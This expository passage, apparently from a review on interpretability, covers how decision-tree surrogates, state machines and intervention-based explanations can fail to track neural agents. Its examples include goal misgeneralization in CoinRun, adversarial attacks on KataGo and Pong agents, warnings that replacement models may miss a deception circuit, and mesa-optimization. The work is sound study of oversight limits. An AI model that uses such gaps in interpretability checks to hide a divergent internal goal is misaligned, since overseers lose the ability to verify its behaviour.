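They also argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true only in a weak sense, because on a single run the activations need to contain only enough information to choose one action. In the example of the robot on ice, that information is whether more than $r$ successes are likelier than not. The estimate of $p$ comes from combining the answers from eleven separate runs and need not be present in the activations during any of them.

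The Sokoban network is almost the reverse case. The theorem doesn't apply to it, but researchers examined and changed the network's parts and showed that its extension filters encode where a pushed box will go, and that the network uses these filters at every tick to build its routes.

A surrogate can still provide evidence of the weaker kind. If a tree gives the same answers as the network to the either-or questions, an experimenter can recover the model from the tree instead. But most distilled trees take only a state as input, so they can't be given a goal. For those that can, overall agreement with the network is a poor measure of how accurate the recovered model will be, because the estimate depends entirely on where the answers switch. If the tree differed from the robot's network on just one of the eleven questions and turned left at $r = 6$, the experimenter would place $p$ between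 about 0.55 and 0.65, which excludes the true value of 0.7.

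## How surrogate and network part ways in new situations

The robot on ice shows that one disagreement between surrogate and network can matter more than ten agreements. Disagreements can also matter because they become common. When the game, the physics or the opponent changes, a surrogate that almost always matched its network may differ from it most of the time.

### How far an agreement figure carries

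Suppose a researcher draws states from a distribution $d$ and finds that surrogate and network disagree in a share $\epsilon$ of them. In a new situation, the states come from another distribution, $d'$. If no state is more than $k$ times as likely under $d'$ as under $d$, the new rate of disagreement is at most $k\epsilon$. To see why, let $D$ be the set of states in which the two choose different actions, and add up the probabilities of those states:

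$$\sum_{s \in D} d'(s) \;\le\; \sum_{s \in D} k\,d(s) \;=\; k\epsilon.$$

With 1 percent disagreement, the bound is 50 percent at $k = 50$ and 100 percent at $k = 100$, where it is uninformative.

The invented ball game from earlier shows that the worst case can happen. Tree A, which ignores the ball's direction, disagreed with the network only in the 100 of 10,000 states where the ball was to the left of the paddle but moving right. Suppose a new level has a bumper on the left that knocks the ball back, so that these states now make up half of the total. They are 50 times as common as before, so tree A disagrees with the network 50 times as often, or half the time. Tree B, which tests only the ball's direction, matches the network in all of these states. Both trees started with 99 percent agreement, so a researcher could not have used that figure to decide which one to trust in the new level.

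No value of $k$ covers a state to which $d$ gives zero probability. Suppose such states make up a share $q$ of the new states, and every other state is at most $k$ times as likely as before. The surrogate and the network then disagree in at most a share $k\epsilon + q$ of the new states. With $\epsilon$ at 1 percent, $k = 5$ and $q$ at 10 percent, the bound is 15 percent, and the surrogate could be wrong in every state that $d$ excludes.

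In practice, rare states are nearly as bad as impossible ones. A state that turns up once in a million draws has a 99 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000. If one in ten states in the new situation is that state, $k$ is 100,000.

A perfect fit on a large sample helps somewhat. As calculated earlier, a one-question cart-pole tree that matches its network in 10,000 independent states disagrees with it in at most about 0.12 percent of states from the same distribution. With $k = 50$, that limit would rise to only 6 percent. But a researcher needs an estimate of $k$ to use any of these figures, which requires knowing roughly which states the new situation will produce.

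The bound can fail even in the original game if the surrogate takes control, because the surrogate's errors can lead to states the network never visits. According to *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), ordinary distillation assumes a fixed data distribution, and sequential decision tasks violate this assumption. The states that DAgger adds come from the original game, so they don't prepare the surrogate for a different game.

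### Thresholds, extrapolation and missing variables

A tree's form determines how it behaves outside its data. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues describe a tree's tests as cuts that divide the state space into regions with one action each. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so if the highest threshold on the pole's angle is 0.1 radians, the tree treats angles of 0.11 and 3 radians the same way.

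A ReLU network has outermost regions too, but its output in each of them is linear and generally keeps changing as the input moves farther out. For example, suppose a hypothetical network controller applies a force of 20 times the angle, and a tree is fitted to its behavior at angles between −0.1 and 0.1, where the forces range from −2 to 2. A tree with four equal regions outputs −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, so its error within that range is at most 0.5. At an angle of 0.3, the network applies a force of 6, while the tree still applies 1.5.

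Many real controllers cap their force, so the network's output also levels off, though not necessarily where the tree's does. With discrete actions, the network compares a score for each action. Outside the data, each score continues along its own straight line, and two of these lines may cross where the tree has no threshold. The network's extrapolation may be poor, since training never tested it either. The exact trees described earlier follow the network everywhere because their endpoints hold the network's formulas.

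A surrogate can also omit a variable that the network uses, if that variable changed little or not at all in the data used to fit the surrogate. Suppose a cart-pole network pushes right when the angle plus 0.1 times the cart's position is positive. If the cart always stayed within 0.1 units of the center, its position contributed at most 0.01 radians, about half a degree, and a tree that tests only the angle would almost always agree with the network. Two units to the right of the center, the position contributes 0.2 radians. The network then pushes right at nearly every angle the rules allow, while the tree still pushes left at half of them.

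Changes in physics work differently from changes in what the agent observes. Pole length and gravity are not among the four numbers that describe the cart-pole state, so a feed-forward network and a tree each still choose the same action in any given state as they did before. The new physics changes only which states occur, so the bound above applies directly. A network with memory could detect the new physics over several steps and adjust, but a tree that reads only the current state cannot imitate that adjustment.

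Small departures don't always grow into failures. The pole-balancing tree that Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled passed all its tests despite its abrupt pushes, because each push corrected the last one before the pole could fall.

Those tests used the same pendulum as the fitting data. A direct test of transfer would require fitting a tree, changing the physics or the rules, and comparing the tree with the network state by state. Such studies seem scarce. Most of the relevant evidence comes from trained agents for which nobody fitted a tree, or from surrogates that are themselves neural networks.

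### A coin that was always at the end

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The short programs "go right, avoiding obstacles" and "go to the coin, avoiding obstacles" would describe the trained agent's behavior on these levels about equally well.

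The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, as with the maze agent that headed for the corner. A surrogate that went to the coin would have agreed with the network throughout training but mispredicted where it went once the coin was moved.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and in effect tested the other program. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, while a crude baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent collected most of its coins because they lay in its way. In one level it jumped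 against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper comes from a company presenting its own remedy, and it scores agents differently than Di Langosco and colleagues do. Di Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin would. "Go right" therefore describes these agents well, but perhaps not completely.

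A small change in training reverses which program still matches the agent's behavior in new situations. In the original study, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that also replicated the original result, varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of each training level. The resulting agent found coins anywhere in a level.

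If a researcher recorded this agent and the original one only on levels with the coin at the far end, the records would probably look much alike, and the same tree might fit both. The researcher could not tell from the tree which agent would turn back for a coin it had passed. The coins' positions in training would be much better evidence.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right, because the coin had always been next to a wall. Di Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so it was not heading for the wall.

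In the same test, the agent's actions conflicted with the trained system's estimates of future reward. The training algorithm got these estimates from a second output, called the critic. Across 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through. Two surrogates could therefore both fit the training levels well but behave differently at the wall. One that chose whichever move led to the highest estimate would stop there, while one fitted to the agent's actions would be more likely to continue.

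### Simplified Transformers and unfamiliar brackets

In the CoinRun studies, two plausible descriptions of an agent predicted different behavior in new situations, but nobody fitted a surrogate to the network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) built simplified versions of trained networks and measured how well they tracked the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The originals were small two-layer Transformers that learned to continue strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers scored only cases in which that bracket was at least ten positions back.

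They simplified the second attention layer, which selects the earlier positions the network uses. One method kept only a few main dimensions of the numbers that determine the selection. Another sorted those numbers into clusters and replaced each with the center of its cluster. A third made the network use only the highest-scoring position. These proxies simplified the network's internal representations and left the rest of it in place. Distilled trees are instead fitted to a network's actions, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

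A simplified version of the network with four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original network on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing was familiar from training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The original also got about 75 percent right on strings nested more deeply than any in training, and it succeeded at depths of 11 and 12, where an eight-dimensional version did poorly. Someone who used either simplified version to predict how the network would perform would have underestimated it.

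Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is often enough to find the right bracket in an easy string, but the harder strings required finer distinctions that the original network also used.

The all-or-nothing version erred in the opposite direction. It passed one test on unfamiliar inputs by tracking the original network closely on new patterns, but it failed another because it was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. That would have led a researcher to overestimate the network.

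The researchers then trained larger Transformers to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models' predictions matched the originals' less well in other programming languages than in Java. The biggest differences arose when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on such words to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in other languages. But agreement was not noticeably lower on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to which bracket comes next. So unfamiliar inputs cause a divergence only if they require something that the simplification removed.

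### When the surrogate does better than the network

A surrogate that outperforms its network is useful to an engineer who wants a controller, but it is a misleading guide to what the network will do.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a modest example of surrogates behaving differently from the network they were trained to copy. The experimenters collected data with a trained network, the teacher, then trained new networks, called students, to copy either its actions or its values. When the experimenters added random noise to the observations, the students kept their original actions more often than the teacher did. When the experimenters blended two observations into one, the students were also more likely than the teacher to choose an action they had chosen for either original.

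The gap is much larger in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where an algorithm chose the noise to do as much damage as possible. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one or three steps on a scale of 255. In Pong, the teacher's score fell to −21, the lowest possible, while the student still scored about as well as the teacher did without an attack. In Road Runner, the teacher's score fell almost to zero. The student withstood the attacks far better, though it never reached the teacher's normal score.

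These student networks were trained with a method designed to make them robust, so the result does not show that ordinary distillation has the same effect. Still, it shows that a stress test on a surrogate can be badly misleading. A researcher who attacked only the Pong student would have concluded that the policy was safe from attacks that made its teacher lose by the largest possible margin.

### A rare response in strong Go programs

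The Pong attacks altered what the network observed. In the board game Go, an opponent can expose hidden behavior just by making legal moves. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training them took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The strongest adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the adversary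 still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo by getting the program to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a typical game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played it or used it to analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Anyone fitting a surrogate to KataGo's ordinary games would have had few or no examples of the weakness. A rule such as "KataGo defends its large groups when they are in danger" might have matched the program's play in nearly all of those games but failed in almost every game against the adversary.

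The weakness would also have been hard to find by studying a close relative of the network. Wang and colleagues tested earlier versions of KataGo, saved during its training. An attack that beat the latest version worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack on the much earlier version did not transfer well to the later two. The versions had different weaknesses even though they shared an architecture and a training process.

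Other strong programs shared the general weakness, but the adversary's exact way of exploiting it was mostly specific to KataGo. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. A Go expert on the research team then learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also used it to beat Leela Zero.

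The researchers compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with the ring broken. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. A version of KataGo trained to resist the attack differed from the original in much the same channels. The cause may lie in those channels, but the researchers did not change them to see whether KataGo's moves would change.

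### Would more varied data solve the problem?

If a surrogate fails because its data lacked certain states, the obvious remedy is to add them. KataGo's developers tried something similar on the network itself. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with the dangerous kind of ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning.

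Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. One used a variant of the ring to win 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. After the developers added examples of this attack, another variant won 56 percent against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. A different adversary beat the December version in 91 percent of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a situation where the rule against repeating a position prevented KataGo from recapturing.

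Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. At moderate search settings, the final KataGo usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the defended program, won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits. The variants of the ring differ only slightly to a human player and are about equally easy to defend against, but the network learned them more or less one at a time. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a Transformer did not remove the weakness either.

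These were attempts to repair a network, but anyone extending a surrogate's data faces a similar difficulty. New examples of a known exception show how the network behaves there, but they may reveal little about a slightly different case if the network does not treat the two alike.

The surrogate may also fail to match the data it already has. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained student networks to copy image classifiers. In some experiments, student and teacher had the same architecture, so the student could have copied the teacher perfectly by arriving at the same weights. Agreement on new images exceeded 99 percent with a small network and many handwritten characters, but stayed below 80 percent with a 56-layer network and photographs of 100 kinds of object, even after the researchers added many artificial images.

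The main obstacle was optimization. Weights that closely matched the teacher's outputs existed, but ordinary training did not find them. A 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79 percent of the images it was trained on. Training it for 5,000 passes through the data, far more than usual, raised this to 83.3 percent. When the researchers started students a quarter of the way from random weights to the teacher's weights, the match was still poor, but starting them three-eighths of the way there led to nearly perfect agreement.

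Adding data somewhat improved agreement on new images, but agreement on the training images fell because the student had more to match. With the most heavily altered images, agreement on the training images fell to about 60 percent.

Stanton and colleagues also found that a student can agree with its teacher largely because both are good at the same task. Two classifiers that are right 75 and 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 70 percent of images. In one set of experiments, students that had learned from a completely different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Surrogates could match game-playing agents for the same reason in states with one obviously good move. A useful control is to fit a second surrogate to a separately trained network and measure how well it agrees with the first network.

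*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) partly revises Stanton and colleagues' finding that students that match their teachers more closely are not always more accurate. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the amount of training data and compared students that learned from a teacher with identical networks that learned from the correct labels. With a tenth of the images in the 100-object set, the networks that learned from labels were 35 percent accurate, and learning from the teacher added about 25 percentage points. With all the images, it added only about two. Students gained the most accuracy at the data sizes where learning from the teacher most increased their agreement with it, although agreement never reached 100 percent.

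In the image experiments, students that learned from a teacher developed internal features more like the teacher's than students that learned from labels did, especially when data were scarce. The students had access only to the teacher's outputs, so copying outputs can sometimes bring the internal computation closer too. But in language models, the students' features were often less like the teacher's than those of networks trained without it. The students also learned from the full set of probabilities the teacher assigned to its answers, and the gains shrank when they received only its top answer. A decision tree fitted to chosen actions gets only that reduced information, and it has no layers of features that could come to resemble the network's.

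These were classifiers and language models, and a tree-fitting algorithm does not search for weights as network training does. The results still show that low agreement does not always mean the surrogate is too small, and that a larger surrogate with more data may not remove the disagreement.

Topin and colleagues avoid the gap by making the tree the policy. They change the task so that the agent must choose its actions using only the answers to questions about the state, such as "is the angle above 0.1?", and each question slightly reduces its reward. A tree can then exactly reproduce the policy of a neural network trained on this altered task, so the two choose the same action in every state, however unusual. But the method produces a new agent, so it can't be used to understand a network that already exists.

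## Explanations built from the network's internals and their own limits

To explain an existing network, researchers can build a simple model from its activations as well as its actions. This avoids one weakness of distilled trees, which researchers fit without looking inside the network. But a critic could object that a similar problem remains. If several simple models fit everything researchers have recorded and altered inside a network, that evidence can't distinguish between them, just as a record of actions can't distinguish between two programs that act alike.

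### Turning a network's memory into a state machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, built models partly from the internals of recurrent networks that play Atari games. At each step, such a network updates a memory of 32 numbers and computes its action from them. Their method replaces this continuous memory with a finite number of states.

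1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each screen.
2. Train a small network to pass each recorded memory through units that can output only −1, 0 or 1, then reconstruct the original memory from those outputs. Train another to do the same for the screen features.
3. Insert both into the original network, so that everything it remembers and sees passes through the three-valued units. If its play suffers, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
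4. Run the combined network and list every memory pattern that occurs, every feature pattern, and which memory pattern follows which.

The list defines a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, an action for each state, and a table giving the next state for each state and observation. Koul and colleagues then used a standard algorithm to merge states into the smallest equivalent machine. The ranges in the table below cover four versions with different numbers of three-valued units.

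| Game | Original network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

On three small invented tasks with known solutions, the method recovered the exact smallest machine in 11 of 12 trials. The Breakout scores show that the method can lose part of the policy. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machine never does. Koul and colleagues attribute such failures to poor reconstruction of rare situations.

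### States that merge because they act alike

Merging states can remove a distinction that the network keeps, even when the smaller machine behaves identically. Suppose the method extracts four states from the network of an imaginary delivery robot.

| State | Action | Next state if it sees a red parcel | If it sees a blue parcel | If it sees the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | wait | Red | Blue | Idle |
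| Red | carry | Red | Red | Release |
| Blue | carry | Blue | Blue | Release |
| Release | let go | Idle | Idle | Idle |

Minimization starts by grouping states that have the same action, which puts Red and Blue together. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups after the same observation. Red and Blue both stay in their group when the robot sees a parcel, and both lead to Release at the counter, so the algorithm merges them into one state, Carrying. The resulting three-state machine takes the same action as the four-state machine after every sequence of these observations.

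The network's memory still differs after a red parcel and after a blue one. Suppose someone installs a new type of counter, where the network releases only blue parcels. Neither machine has an entry for this counter, but a researcher with the four-state machine would have reason to test it with the network in both the Red and the Blue state. A researcher with the three-state machine might test it once, with a blue parcel, and wrongly conclude that the robot releases every parcel there.

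Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found this kind of merging in practice. In the smallest machines for Pong and Bowling, a single state covered screens that meant quite different things to a human player. They therefore returned to the unmerged machines and simplified only the diagrams, for example by drawing a long fixed sequence of states as a single arrow. The simplified diagrams still showed the decision points, which are the states where the next step depends on what the agent sees.

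Danesh and colleagues' Pong machine had one decision point, at the start of each round, where it entered one of three loops. Its choice depended on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A tool for measuring the influence of each part of the screen highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for evidence of strategy. When the researchers forced the machine to take the same loop every time, it still scored 21. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen.

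The two studies therefore support different accounts of Pong networks trained in much the same way. In Koul and colleagues' smallest machine, each observation leads to the same action regardless of the current state, so they concluded that the policy needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues' pruned machine instead plays from memory alone, without using the screen. Both machines win every point because the game was deterministic and each moment has its own screen. The pruned machine shows that the agent could play without the screen, but not that the network ignores it.

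Missing transitions may also have increased the merging. A table with 380 states and 374 observations has 142,120 cells, and a game that unfolds much the same way each time will fill few of them. The minimization algorithm was designed for incomplete tables, so it can merge two states unless the recorded transitions distinguish them.

The method is more convincing on tasks with some randomness. For cart-pole, Danesh and colleagues' pruned machine has four states and two decision points, and it switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. For the lunar lander, however, each of the two pruned machines had more than 1,300 states and at least 184 decision points, too many for a readable explanation.

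### Matching the effects of interventions

Changing corresponding parts of a simple model and a network is a more direct way to compare them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with interchange interventions. The researcher writes a program with named intermediate variables and assigns each variable to some of the network's units. The program and the network then run on the same input, the base, but one variable and its assigned units are set to the values they would have on another input, the source. In the network, this is activation patching, and the program predicts the resulting output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the program and the network give the same output.

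One of their examples is a tiny network that computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are true. With inputs $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. The program stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks whether both are true. Geiger and colleagues assign the first variable to $h_1$ and the second to $h_2$.

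In one example, the base input has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and the source input has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Copying the first variable from the source gives the program two true values, and it outputs "true". Copying $h_1$ from the source gives the network $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, and it outputs "false". The two outputs differ for six of the 32 possible swaps (16 for each variable), so the accuracy is 81.25 percent.

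Interchange intervention training adjusts the network to reduce these mismatches. In the example, a single update brought the accuracy to 100 percent. The networks before and after the update give the same answer on every ordinary input, but they respond differently to swaps of internal values.

The update also produced a new network. To explain an existing agent, one must keep the agent unchanged and train the surrogate to reproduce the effects of swaps made inside the agent. If the surrogate's loss reaches zero on every swap, it matches that part of the agent's causal organization, but only under the chosen assignment of variables to units. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the training method to predict glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different assignments can give different results.

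### Replacement models and proxy fidelity

Researchers who study language models often replace part of a network with a substitute that is easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder encodes a layer's activations as a few features from a long learned list, then reconstructs the activations from those features. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, also using only a few features at a time. Researchers then try to name the features and trace their effects on one another.

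*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the main difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. A replacement can accurately reproduce the original network's activations or outputs using a different computation, so it may contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

A made-up layer with two units shows how this could happen. One unit is 1 if the ball is on the right of the screen and −1 if it is on the left. The other is 1 if the ball is high and −1 if it is low. Later layers use the two units separately. A sparse autoencoder could learn four features, one for each corner of the screen, and reconstruct the activations perfectly with one feature active at a time. Separate features for left, right, high and low would need two active at a time, so training that penalizes active features would favor the corners. A researcher might then report that the network has a "top left" detector, although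 no part of the original network responds specifically to that combination.

The opposite error, missing a mechanism that the original network has, matters more for safety. The review points out that finding no circuit for deception in a replacement model does not show that the original network has none. It suggests testing replacements with interchange interventions and reporting how much of the original's computation the analysis covered. The choice of inputs also matters, because Friedman and colleagues' simplified Transformers kept most of the original network but still diverged from it on unfamiliar strings.

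### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Interventions would fully answer the critic's objection if just one explanation could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try almost every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, the parity of two bits.

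Many researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task on its own, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the units' activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

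Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out. XOR can be written as many formulas, such as "either input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas and found 159 ways to match the formulas' steps to groups of units with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

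These totals exaggerate the disagreement. They count the same algorithm in different units as separate explanations, and they count two circuits separately even if they differ only by a part that doesn't affect the answer. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so few inputs could expose a wrong explanation. But the two formulas are different algorithms, and every swap in the test was consistent with both.

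Larger networks allowed more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training the same network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because each unit had to compute more. An agent that plays a game has many more units than these networks but also a much harder task, so the experiments don't show how many explanations would fit it.

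Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one circuit, and they doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected because it uses one extra unit. They also suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which of the two formulas the network uses.

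Researchers have also had to revise careful explanations of trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. One team explained the networks' method using representation theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are certain subsets of a group. A third team found both explanations incomplete and proposed a framework that covers them.

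### When any mapping is allowed

In all these tests, the experimenter has to decide what in the network corresponds to each variable in the program. Single units may be the wrong choice, as the AND network shows. The combination $0.5h_1 - 0.05h_2$ depends only on $a$, and $0.45h_2 - 0.05h_1$ depends only on $b$. If the experimenter swaps these combinations instead of the units, the original network matches the program on all 32 swaps without further training. The 81.25 percent accuracy is therefore evidence against the claim that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second, but not against the program itself.

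Researchers therefore often transform a layer's activations, swap part of the result and reverse the transformation. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as the combinations above, though causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto practically any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, that suitable activations in each layer can produce any possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

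The reason is roughly that, if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute any of the algorithm's intermediate values from them, even values the network never computes. After a swap, the mapping can select activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The match then comes from the mapping, much as the sensible replies of Block's conversational machine come from its programmers.

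Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on language models that complete the sentence about John and Mary. Their algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks the name that should come next. A nonlinear mapping achieved 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with two small models that never learned the task.

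Linear mappings were more informative. In a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. This is some reason to prefer linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Other research has found features that networks encode nonlinearly, and a linear mapping could miss these.

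The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a mapping trained on some examples will work on others. Sutter and colleagues' mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names, so testing it on more sentences with those names would not have revealed the failure.

### How much looking inside adds

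Evidence from inside a network can fit several explanations, but it rules out many that actions alone cannot. For the AND network, a complete record of behavior contains four answers. Eight of the 32 swaps use the same input as base and source, so they repeat ordinary behavior, and the other 24 give new observations. The networks before and after training agree on all four ordinary answers but differ on six of those 24 swaps. In general, $n$ inputs give $n(n-1)$ new swaps for each variable, or almost 100 million per variable for 10,000 game states.

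The swap that produced 0.95 is weaker evidence than some of the other observations because it combined $h_1 = 0.45$ with $h_2 = 0.5$, a pair that no input to the network produces. An explanation could fail on this swap and still correctly describe how the network ordinarily operates. It could also succeed only because the swap activated a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Méloux and colleagues report that critics raised this problem with one mapping method. Its defenders replied that its explanations still help people predict and manipulate the network, which is a weaker claim than saying they describe its normal computation.

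Researchers can make it harder for a wrong explanation to pass these tests by chance. They can limit the complexity of the mapping in advance, choose it using one set of swaps and test it on swaps that involve new inputs. They can also apply the same procedure to an untrained network. If the explanation fits that network equally well, the fit is not evidence about what training produced. Researchers can also test whether the explanation predicts the effect of a different kind of change. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the filters that they thought extended routes, and the agent solved a level much larger than any in its training. One would expect this result if their account of the filters is right, but not if it fit the earlier data by accident.

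How much these tests add depends mainly on how narrow the claim is. For the cheese-tracking channels in the maze agent, the claim was only that certain activations carry the cheese's position and affect the agent's moves. Copying those activations from other mazes gave good evidence for this, which no record of the agent's moves could have provided. The claims about attention heads certified by He and colleagues were similarly narrow. The tests can add much less to a claim about a network's whole algorithm. In the XOR network, exhaustive swaps did not distinguish between two formulas, and with an unrestricted mapping they might not rule out any formula.

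## Inferring what an agent is pursuing from its actions

Claims about goals are harder to test than claims about a single feature, partly because people use "goal" to mean several things. Suppose a programmer trains a warehouse robot by giving it one point for each parcel it puts on the packing shelf. A green lamp hangs above that shelf throughout training. At least four things could count as the robot's goal.

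- The training reward, which is one point per parcel on the packing shelf. The programmer wrote it, so nobody has to infer it.
- A reward function that fits the robot's behavior. One point per parcel left under a green lamp fits just as well, because the lamp and the shelf were always in the same place.
- An internally represented target that steers the robot's actions. Some of the network's activations might hold the lamp's position, so that changing them would send the robot elsewhere.
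- The outcome the robot expects. Its network might predict that the parcel will end up on the shelf, even on a day when someone has taken the shelf away.

A reward function that fits the robot's behavior can differ from the one used to train it. If someone moves the lamp to the canteen and the robot starts delivering parcels there, a reward for delivering parcels to the lamp still fits its behavior, but the training reward does not. The robot may also have no internal target, since a stored list of moves could earn the same reward. A decision tree distilled from the robot's actions mainly provides evidence about which reward functions fit its behavior.

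### Behavioral and internal objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes between being optimized for something and optimizing for something. A locksmith files a key until it fits a lock, but the key doesn't search for anything. Like the locksmith, a training algorithm searches, looking through possible weights for ones that score well. The paper calls this algorithm the base optimizer and calls the standard it uses to score the weights the base objective.

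A trained network might also run its own search, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one it scores highest. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the standard used in its search the mesa-objective. The base objective and the mesa-objective can differ because training selects networks for their results, not for the standard they apply internally. Making the two match is the inner alignment problem.

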